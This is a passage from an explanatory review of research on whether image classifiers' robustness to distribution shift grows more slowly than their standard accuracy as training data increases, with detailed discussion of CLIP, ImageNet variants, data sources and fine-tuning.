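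The extra images still helped on new photographs. The networks moved up the usual line, so every gain in standard accuracy brought the usual gain on ImageNetV2. In the calculation above, more data of the same kind left m and b unchanged. Taori and colleagues caution that they drew the subsets at random, whereas real datasets become more varied as they grow. They add that all the subsets were smaller than ImageNet, and that more data may improve effective robustness only once standard accuracy is nearly saturated.

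Networks trained on larger datasets showed small and uneven gains in effective robustness. Noisy Student, which used 300 million Google images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the line predicted a loss of 8.6, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs reached 1.5, and a ResNet-152 trained on a far smaller collection, 11,000 classes from the full ImageNet, reached 2.1. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images as Noisy Student had −0.23. The networks differ in design and training method, so these figures can't isolate the effect of data, but effective robustness doesn't appear to rise with the amount of data.

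Pretraining on more data raised accuracy by more points on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs, but it removed a slightly smaller share of the errors. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2.17% to 11.41%, which removed about 9% of its errors. On ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, the same kind of pretraining added only 0.9 points, but this removed 11% of the errors.

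ImageNet-A's filter, which makes scores climb steeply, also contributed to the nine-point gain. On the unfiltered renditions in ImageNet-R, the same pretraining added only about one point. Pretraining on more images did not always help on ImageNet-A. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes, accuracy fell to 1.56%.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of the pretraining set and the length of training independently. The team pretrained a large ResNet on between 1 million and 13 million images from the full ImageNet, for between 112,000 and 1.12 million steps, and fine-tuned each version on the standard training set. With the most data and the longest training, the network made 20 to 30% fewer errors on most of the shifted tests than with the least data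 and the shortest training, so part of this reduction comes from longer training. But the longest training helped only with the full 13 million images. With smaller sets, it gave worse results than a medium length, probably because the network overfitted.

Djolonga and colleagues conclude that larger models and datasets disproportionately improve robustness but only marginally improve standard accuracy. This is the opposite of the claim that robustness lags behind accuracy. Measuring gains in percentage points may explain some of the difference, because removing the same share of errors adds more points on the test where a model makes more errors.

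The most useful figures for comparing how fast robustness and accuracy grow come from *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). They assembled training sets for 100 of ImageNet's classes and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set. The shifted score is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, using only the classes in each benchmark that are among those 100.

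| Training images (approximate) | Standard accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |

From the first row to the last, shifted accuracy grew faster than standard accuracy by all three measures. It rose by 28 percentage points against 6, or 1.16 logits against 0.64, and errors fell by 48% against 44%. Yet the network reached 87% on the standard test with 120,000 images and only 70% on the shifted tests with 2.4 million. If shifted accuracy kept rising by the same average number of logits with each doubling of the data, it would reach 87% with about 35 million images, nearly 300 times as many as the standard test required. The real number would probably be higher, because the gains were already shrinking.

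The table doesn't show the effect of quantity alone, because the larger sets added pictures from other sources, including two web collections. Ordinary ImageNet also has about 1.2 million images, but spread over 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on it scored 95.6% on the standard test and only 50.5% on the shifted ones. The rise to 70% may therefore come as much from new kinds of picture as from the number of pictures.

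Trained on 2.4 million images, the network was about as robust on these classes as a ResNet-50 version of CLIP trained on 400 million. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness doesn't require a huge dataset, but their network had a much narrower task than CLIP. Its images cover only 100 classes, with about 24,000 images per class. CLIP's images came from a search for 500,000 terms, with an average of 800 images per term.

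Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 existing models. A ResNet-50 pretrained on roughly 940 million images averaged 74% on the shifted tests for the 100 classes, compared with 50% for one trained on ImageNet alone. A better design could produce similar gains without more images. VOLO, a vision transformer from 2021, scored 15 to 51 points higher than the older VGG-16 on the four tests, although both were trained on the same 1.2 million images.

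### Scaling studies from 2025

Newer studies cover much larger training sets, but few were designed to compare how fast robustness and accuracy grow. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered pictures by changing colours, laying geometric patterns over them or adding other objects, and they also used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. For each model they measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that the model gets wrong after the change. Although the word "attack" may suggest otherwise, they did not tailor the changes to any particular model.

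Averaged over six types of change, the attack success rate in percent was

55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

Models trained on ten times as much data thus had a rate about 3.2 points lower. But larger models also tend to have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues included model size in the formula, ten times as much data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 12.5. Over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first formula predicts a fall of about 13 points and the second a fall of 2. This division between data and model size is uncertain because it is based on 36 models of many different designs. Among CLIP models of the same design, those trained on larger sets were almost always more robust, which suggests that the effect of data is not negligible.

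Attack success rate can also fall without robustness improving faster than accuracy. In relative terms, AlexNet's accuracy is 22% lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and the accuracy of the best network in the original ImageNetV2 study is 13% lower. This difference would count as a large gain in robustness under the approximation Zimmerli and colleagues use for ImageNet-R, where the original pictures are missing. But both networks lie close to the same line relating ImageNetV2 accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, so their effective robustness is near zero.

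Comparing existing models leaves such confusions in place, and training new ones avoids many of them. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, trained CLIP and a related model called MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. They used 15 versions of each and up to 11 amounts of training, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion image–text pairs. To the zero-shot error rates they fitted curves of the form

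error = A × (D + B)^(−α) + E

Here D is the number of pairs processed, α sets how fast the error falls, and E is the error that would remain however many pairs the model processed. A similar curve, with computing power in place of D, predicted 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet for a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs, about four times the largest amount in the fit. Another team had measured 79.2% for such a model.

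Nezhurina and colleagues found the same trends on the shifted versions of ImageNet as on the original, with CLIP ahead after little training and MaMMUT ahead after more. They compared how fast the two methods improve, so we can infer little from the matching trends about whether either method improves more slowly on the shifted tests than on ImageNet.

The logit formula assumes that accuracy keeps rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data. If the error on a shifted test instead levels off at a remaining error E above the target, no amount of data is enough.

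Gains from more data show signs of levelling off in the largest experiment so far. Wang and colleagues trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image–text pairs, drawing the smaller sets at random from the largest. Each model processed 100 billion pairs, so the one with the smallest set was trained on each pair about 100 times. The tests didn't include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet. The closest substitute is Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. Wang and colleagues matched 21,000 of these photographs to ImageNet classes. The table shows the zero-shot accuracy of their largest model.

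| Training pairs | ImageNet (%) | Dollar Street (%) | Dollar Street, poorest homes (%) | Dollar Street, richest homes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4 | 50.0 | 32.3 | 64.5 |
| 10 billion | 74.4 | 51.4 | 33.9 | 66.9 |
| 100 billion | 75.1 | 52.6 | 34.1 | 66.1 |

Over the whole range, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on Dollar Street and 4.7 on ImageNet, or 0.10 and 0.24 logits. The gap between the poorest and the richest homes stayed at 32 points. These results are some of the better evidence that robustness can grow more slowly than accuracy, but they aren't consistent. From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the largest model gained more on Dollar Street than on ImageNet. A smaller model gained 1.2 points on ImageNet in that step and lost 0.9 on Dollar Street, so differences of about a point may be noise.

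As the training data grew, the largest model became much better at identifying where Dollar Street pictures came from, but its accuracy on the objects in them rose much less. With ten labelled examples per place, its location accuracy rose from 35.4% to 40.9% and then to 46.3%. This gain seems to favour very large datasets, but identifying a region is a different skill from recognising an object in an unfamiliar setting.

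The ImageNet column also shows that a flattening curve greatly increases the result of the data calculation. The first tenfold increase in data added 0.20 logits and the second only 0.04. For a shifted test on which the model scores 0.5 logits lower, the factor 10^(b/s) is therefore about 300 at the first rate and more than a trillion at the second, even though the gap between the tests is the same. Orhan's estimates of millions or billions of years of video are so large for a similar reason.

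### Translation and document retrieval

If robustness inherently grew more slowly than accuracy, the same pattern should appear in other tasks. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German translation models on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They measured the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct translation a low probability, and fitted

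loss = α × (1/D + C)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs, in millions, and C depends on the model's capacity. The exponent p sets how fast the loss falls, and α sets its overall level. As long as the model is large enough for its data, the loss falls roughly as D^(−1/4).

Bansal and colleagues fitted this curve to test sets from news, patents, Wikipedia and the web, and most had similar exponents. The loss on unfamiliar text therefore fell at about the same proportional rate as the loss on text like the training data. The reason for this is an open question.

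If two test sets share the exponent p but have levels α₁ and α₂, the second needs (α₂/α₁)^(1/p) times as much data to reach the same loss. Bansal and colleagues calculate this factor for two model designs, and the same algebra applies to two test sets. With p = 1/4, a test set with twice the loss needs 2⁴, or 16, times as much data. The factor is fixed when the exponents are equal. If they differed, it would grow as the target became stricter, as it does for images when the slope m is below 1.

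Evidence from document retrieval goes further against the claim. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) tested models that convert search queries and passages of text into lists of numbers and pick the passages closest to each query. The models trained on between 30,000 and 480,000 matched queries and passages, in English and in Chinese. The paper compared their effectiveness, meaning performance on the kind of data they had learned from, with their performance on other collections. The English comparison used 18 of these and the Chinese one five, from areas such as medicine and online shopping.

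More data improved performance on the unfamiliar collections more than it improved effectiveness, while a larger model improved effectiveness more. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset contains more varied examples, which help a model separate relevant from irrelevant passages in unfamiliar material.

This is good evidence that no general law makes robustness lag behind accuracy, but it is weak evidence about images. The retrieval models had already learned from large amounts of text, so the study varied the amount of data only in the last stage of training, over a 16-fold range. Liu and colleagues also used a measure based on the probability a model assigns to the right passage when it appears among 256 random wrong ones. As with images, a different unit might change whether robustness or accuracy appears to grow faster.

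## Does the kind of training data matter more than the amount?

The kind of training images largely determines how much accuracy a model keeps when the test images change, while the amount mostly determines how accurate it is before the change. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, which in 2021 did far better on new photographs and drawings than ImageNet-trained networks with the same standard accuracy. Part of that lead came from CLIP's training on web images, which include many drawings and casual snapshots like those in the tests.

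### How CLIP learns, and what it scores

CLIP uses one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for text, then compares the lists. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, explains that during training the model has to pick out the text that came with each image from 32,768 randomly sampled texts.

Let s(i, j) be the similarity between the lists for image i and text j. The model turns these similarities into probabilities:

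p(j given i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)

The sum runs over all the texts in the batch, and τ controls how much of the probability goes to the closest match. For an image with three candidate texts whose s/τ values are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the true text for each image and of the true image for each text.

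Zero-shot classification uses the same formula but replaces the captions with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog". OpenAI first tried training a model to write each image's caption, but the matching task was 4 to 10 times as efficient in reaching a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

The next table compares the best CLIP model of 2021 with a ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet. They have the same standard accuracy.

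| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 because it keeps only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the two ResNets make similar mistakes. No such filter explains the results on the other tests. CLIP's lead is small on ImageNetV2, which follows ImageNet's collection procedure.

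### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its scores alone don't show which difference made it more robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in classification, and the training task of matching images to captions.

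"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) isolated the effect of captions by comparing them with class labels on the same images. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so Fang et al. recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They then trained one network on these captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels. On most of the shifted tests, both networks fell on roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to shifted accuracy. Captions therefore added no effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test beyond what the line predicts.

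Captions also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, from 48.7% for the label-trained network to 31.5% for the caption-trained one. When Fang and colleagues replaced the captions with phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, CLIP's method reached 50.5%, so the loss came from the captions' wording, not the matching task. Starting with CLIP's own text network, which had learned from all 400 million pairs, made the new model more accurate but no more robust relative to its accuracy.

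These models were weak. The caption-trained network recognised only 2.7% of the sketches, so a difference would be hard to see on that test. A second experiment used more images, a 15-million-image subset of the Flickr collection YFCC. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label.

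| Training on 15 million Flickr images | ImageNet (%) | Average on shifted tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images alone, then labels found by word search | 35.7 | 18.8 |

So a model without a language network nearly matched CLIP on both measures. Text prompts didn't explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred trials with different wordings, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet's images with other matching tasks showed little or no effective robustness.

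The remaining possible causes were the number of images and their source. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number because training on random subsets of ImageNet doesn't change effective robustness, and concluded that the source was the main cause. The evidence against captions is strong because it comes from comparing models trained on the same images. The evidence from comparing Flickr with ImageNet is weaker because standard accuracy was measured on ImageNet's own test images. A 2023 study found that the ranking of YFCC-trained and ImageNet-trained models reversed when YFCC images were used as the standard test. Fang and colleagues also credit the diversity of the web images, but they did not vary diversity separately from the source.

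A year later, Feuer and colleagues still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, because its training task, images and captions had all changed at once.

### Comparing and mixing web sources

If the source matters, data from some parts of the web should produce more robust models than data from others. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, each with 5 to 15 million image–text pairs.

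| Source | Pairs (millions) | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock, a seller of stock pictures | 15 | ImageNet-Sketch; among the best on ImageNet-R |
| LAION | 15 | among the best on ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions, from assorted web pages | 12 | among the best on ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps, from 350 Reddit forums | 12 | ObjectNet |
| YFCC, from Flickr | 15 | none of these tests |
| WIT, from Wikipedia | 5 | none of these tests |

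"Best" here means the highest accuracy on a robustness test relative to standard accuracy. No source came first on every test, and on ImageNetV2 all six produced the same line relating the two accuracies. Some of the pattern is to be expected from the kinds of pictures each source contains. Stock agencies sell many illustrations, and Reddit users post snapshots of things at home, which resemble ObjectNet's pictures more than professional photographs do. Wikipedia's careful editing gave its images no general advantage.

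Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of two sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. When they trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines for the two sources, and it stayed there when they used all 30 million pairs. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave almost the same line as training one model on the mixture, so developers can estimate a mixture's robustness without training on it.

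Nguyen and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of a two-class problem. Each dataset has a direction that best separates the classes, and noise blurs the examples around it. On the probit scale, accuracy on a test is approximately

c × q × k × √n

Here c measures how well the test's direction agrees with that of the training data (1 is perfect agreement), q is higher when the test examples are less noisy, n is the number of training examples, and k covers everything else about training. For a standard test (1) and a shifted test (2), the slope of the line relating the two accuracies is

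slope = (c₂ × q₂) / (c₁ × q₁)

Both n and k cancel out, so more data of the same kind moves a model along its line but can't change the slope. Data from a different source changes c₁ and c₂, and therefore the line.

Suppose the two tests are equally noisy, and a training source has c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 0.4. The slope is 0.5, so a model with 84% standard accuracy gets 69% on the shifted test. Four times as much data raises the two scores to 98% and 84%. With the original amount of data, a source with c₁ = c₂ = 0.6 would give 77% on both tests, which is 8 points higher than the first source on the shifted test and 7 points lower on the standard one.

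In this model, the slope for a mixture always lies between the slopes for its parts, as in the experiments. Real networks are far more complicated, so the model is only a possible explanation for this pattern. It also predicts that a robust model can improve a noisy collection by selecting the examples that fit its own direction. LAION's makers did something similar when they discarded every image–text pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3.

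Nguyen and colleagues call this effect "dilution", but the word can mislead. A mixture's robustness falls between that of its best and worst sources, so adding web images to ImageNet can help even though adding YFCC to LAION lowers the line. A lower line doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because a larger mixture can move the model further along it. The best source also differs from test to test, so a developer who doesn't know what images to expect may still prefer a mixture.

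These experiments used at most 30 million pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the results should hold at larger scale, because CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same line as the original CLIP models. If so, CLIP's extra data made it much more accurate on every test but did not increase its robustness at a given accuracy.

Selecting data also affects standard accuracy. Mishra and colleagues used WordNet's list of concepts to reduce the share of common subjects in their Facebook and Instagram pictures and to repeat pictures of rare ones. This raised a small model's accuracy on ImageNet from 65.4% to 72.7%. But ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the selection also made the training data more like the test data.

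### What happens when a robust model trains on ImageNet?

OpenAI suggested that ordinary classifiers resemble students who prepare for an exam by studying only past papers. To test this, the company trained a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled images. Standard accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted tests fell slightly. Accuracy fell most on the renditions in ImageNet-R (4.7 points) and on ObjectNet (3.8), and less on the sketches (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). The only clear gain was 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet.

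Even that gain was no more than standard accuracy predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this line to ImageNet-trained models:

logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(standard accuracy) − 0.4896

Zero-shot CLIP had a predicted score of 64.2% and an actual score of 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.9 points. After the model was trained on ImageNet, its predicted score was 75.8% and its actual score was about 75.9%, so its effective robustness was almost gone.

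Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss during fine-tuning. They started with large ResNets that Google had pretrained on JFT, its collection of labelled images. They then fine-tuned these networks on ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose at first, then declined. By the end of fine-tuning it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained on ImageNet from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point.

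A network can lose effective robustness even as its accuracy on a robustness benchmark improves. This happened to the fine-tuned networks on ImageNetV2, because their standard accuracy rose faster. CLIP's losses on drawings and household objects are more serious, since its accuracy on those tests dropped.

The JFT networks also provide separate evidence for Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions are not the cause of CLIP's robustness. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's, which let them test one of the networks without any fine-tuning. Its standard accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was as high, even though it had learned from labels rather than captions.

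The two studies differ, however, on the amount of data. Andreassen and colleagues pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10's small images. The peak in effective robustness rose with the number of pretraining images, then levelled off, perhaps because training always lasted the same number of steps. Fang and colleagues had ruled out the number of images as a cause of effective robustness using subsets of ImageNet, where the training images and the standard test come from the same source. More data may therefore add effective robustness when it comes from a different source than the standard test, at least while the model is being fine-tuned.

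At their peak, the pretrained networks also made different mistakes from the standard models. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison, and the best pretrained network got 10% of those right, or 237 images. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 and found no pattern. Images that every classifier gets wrong are often mislabeled, so in some of these cases the network's answer may have been wrong but happened to match the wrong label.

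Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve the robustness, but none worked. They tested whether the network loses it by forgetting what it learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't preserve any more of the effective robustness, so forgetting the old task can't be the whole explanation. Keeping the original class list didn't help, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

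A simple remedy called WiSE-FT worked better for CLIP. It averages each weight, or adjustable number, in the model before and after fine-tuning:

averaged weight = (1 − a) × original weight + a × fine-tuned weight

Setting a = 0 gives the original zero-shot model, and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between gave clearly higher accuracy on the shifted tests than ordinary fine-tuning did, while keeping most or all of the gain in standard accuracy. The method needs no extra images and no extra compute when the model runs. It requires a model that can already do the task before fine-tuning, which a network pretrained without labels or captions usually can't.

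### Had CLIP already seen pictures like those in the tests?

A web-trained model's training data can include copies of test images, but such copies explain almost none of CLIP's advantage. CLIP's developers searched for them in 35 test datasets. They found none in nine of the datasets, and the median share of copied images was 2.2%. Excluding the copies changed CLIP's accuracy by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and by at most 0.6. ObjectNet's pictures couldn't have been copied, because its makers took them after CLIP's training data was collected.

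It is harder to rule out pictures similar to the test images in the training data than to rule out copies. Even if a model has never seen a particular sketch of a goldfish, it may have learned from thousands of other sketches. CLIP did poorly on some simple images that were rare in its training data. It got 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST right, while OpenAI reports 99.75% for people. LAION-C tests the same weakness with distortions that are rare on the web.

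In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP is robust because its training data contains pictures similar to the test images. For each test image, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was closer still. They then trained new CLIP models on the rest of LAION. These models had seen nothing closer to the test images than an ImageNet-trained network has. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so close matches between individual pictures can't explain most of CLIP's robustness.

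The same team also trained a model on only the LAION pictures that were similar to the test images. There were about 100 million of these, a quarter of the original collection, and the model was as robust as one trained on the full set. This supports the view that the choice of pictures matters more than their number. But the team selected the pictures using the test images, which a developer preparing for unknown conditions wouldn't have.

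In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles from the training data instead of individual pictures. They used their program for telling photographs from renditions to build one training set of only photographs and another of only renditions. CLIP models trained only on photographs did much worse on the drawings and other renditions in the tests than models trained on ordinary web data. They concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles comes from having seen those styles in training.

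The two results are compatible because the 2023 filter left most of the drawings. It might have removed the sketches most similar to a test sketch of a goldfish, but it kept many less similar goldfish sketches, as well as sketches of boats, chairs and horses. A model can still learn from these how lines on paper relate to objects, and it can learn from photographs what a goldfish looks like. A model trained without any drawings has to work out how lines relate to objects from photographs alone, which is the problem ImageNet-Sketch originally posed for ImageNet-trained networks.

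So CLIP generalises mostly to new pictures in familiar styles. This is useful, since a system that must recognise drawings can learn from drawings. But it also makes scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch weak evidence of how a web-trained model would handle a style it has never seen. The style experiments don't show whether the same is true of ObjectNet, which uses photographs of objects in unusual positions rather than a separate style.

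### The strongest models in 2026

Mishra and colleagues compare their Xray model with other recent models on all of these tests. Each model is a frozen pretrained network with a final layer trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | A (%) | R (%) | Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xray (Meta) | 10 or 15 billion, plus videos | 89.3 | 81.4 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
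| Perception Encoder (Meta) | 5.4 billion | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (Google) | 10 billion | 89.1 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| DINOv3 (Meta) | 1.7 billion | 88.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 (Meta) | 142 million | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Web-DINO (Meta) | 2 billion | 85.9 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 learned from images with text, while the three DINO models learned from images alone. DINOv3 comes within 2 points of SigLIP 2 on every test and beats it on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. This is further evidence that captions aren't necessary for robustness.

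The amount of training data alone doesn't explain how the models rank. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images that its developers selected for similarity to ImageNet and other established datasets. Web-DINO is a much larger model and learned from about 14 times as many web images, yet it scores lower on every test except ObjectNet. That exception fits the other evidence that different data sources help with different shifts. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

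The top models on ImageNetV2 retain little effective robustness after training on ImageNet, although five years of progress have greatly raised accuracy. Xray and DINOv3 both scored 81.4%, while Andreassen and colleagues' line predicts 81.3% for Xray and 80.0% for DINOv3. By this measure, Xray's effective robustness is about 0.1 points and DINOv3's is 1.4, compared with 5.9 for zero-shot CLIP.

Among the four strongest models, ObjectNet scores have the widest range, from 78.6% to 83.8%. ImageNet-A scores have a range of 4.4 points, but wrong labels may cap them at about 90%, and Xray and Perception Encoder are already within about a point of that. ImageNet-A remains useful for weaker models. In a separate zero-shot comparison by Mishra and colleagues, Xray scored 68.6% on it, and seven other models of up to 3 billion parameters scored between 14.9% and 53.1%.

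ImageNet-R is close to saturated, although Xray makes 37% fewer errors on it than DINOv3. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch barely distinguish the top four models. All four score only in the low seventies on ImageNet-Sketch, so either they share a weakness or many of the sketches don't show enough detail to choose among 1,000 classes.

Models with similar scores on these tests can still perform very differently on other images. Mishra and colleagues measured how well models detect whether an Instagram video and an advertisement are about similar things, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A mid-sized Xray model scored 67.0 and a Perception Encoder of the same class scored 56.1, although mid-sized models from the two families both reach 83.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Xray was trained on Facebook and Instagram posts, so these images were familiar to it, though Mishra and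 colleagues present the result as evidence that it handles unfamiliar images better.

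## Why might robustness need more data than accuracy?

The most likely reason is that ordinary image collections contain few pictures like those in robustness tests. For example, most cows in a training set stand on grass and very few stand in thick fog, so a classifier can score well by recognising grass while learning little about fog. Researchers have also proved that robustness can require more data than accuracy, but their theorems are about image changes designed to make a classifier fail, and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A don't contain such changes.

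The explanations differ in what they predict when a training set grows but its source stays the same.

| Explanation | Predicted effect of more images from the same source | Tests it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts: background or texture predicts the label | little, unless some images break the link | ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch |
| Rare conditions: few examples of fog, drawings or odd angles | slow gains as rare examples accumulate | ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet |
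| Theorems on the number of examples | gains, but more examples needed when images have more pixels | adversarial attacks |
| Law on model size | a smooth fit only if the model grows too | adversarial attacks |

None of them fits ImageNetV2 especially well, because its makers changed as little as possible and much of the drop comes from harder pictures.

### Background and texture as shortcuts

If 99% of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a classifier that recognises cows only by the grass gets 1% of them wrong. It still gets 1% wrong in a set ten times as large from the same source, so more data doesn't make the shortcut less accurate. The larger set does contain ten times as many cows off grass, and a flexible model may learn from those. If every cow stands on grass, the model has no such examples to learn from, however large the set is.

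Texture can be a shortcut too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin, and had ten people and four networks classify them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Networks can also classify many ImageNet pictures from texture alone. A modified ResNet-50 that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and ignores how they are arranged, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network.

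The team then repainted every ImageNet training picture by style transfer, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The number of pictures was the same, so the earlier preference for texture came from the content of the original pictures rather than from having too few of them. But the network's top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, against 76.1% after normal training. Texture helps identify objects in photographs, so training for standard accuracy rewards its use. Training on both versions raised accuracy to 74.6% and also made ResNet-50 more robust on ImageNet-C.

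The cue-conflict test may exaggerate the preference for texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that the test's pictures contain more texture than shape, partly because the texture also fills the background. The more the background resembled the texture, the more often ResNet-50 chose texture. A preference for shape doesn't guarantee robustness. AlexNet chose shape 42.9% of the time, almost twice as often as ResNet-50, but made more mistakes on ImageNet-C.

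### When more data lowers accuracy under a shift

Accuracy on shifted images usually rises with standard accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can instead fall as standard accuracy rises when some training labels are wrong and the model memorises them.

In their simplest experiment, each example has 300 features. One determines the correct label, and the other 299 are irrelevant "nuisance" features. A fifth of the training labels are wrong. The useful feature can't account for the wrong labels, so a classifier that fits them has to give weight to nuisance features. This does little harm on data like the training set, but it causes mistakes when a shift moves the nuisance features in an unfavourable direction. A larger training set contains more wrong labels to fit, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. As the training set grew, standard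 accuracy rose and accuracy under the shift fell, whereas both rose when the labels were all correct.

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the damage. Suppose a classifier uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the shift pushes against those weights, σ how much the shift varies, and C the largest score the classifier gives to an unshifted example. If C is at most kτγ, the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one with a probability of at least

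1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the probability is at least 46% for 20 nuisance features and more than 99.9% for 100.

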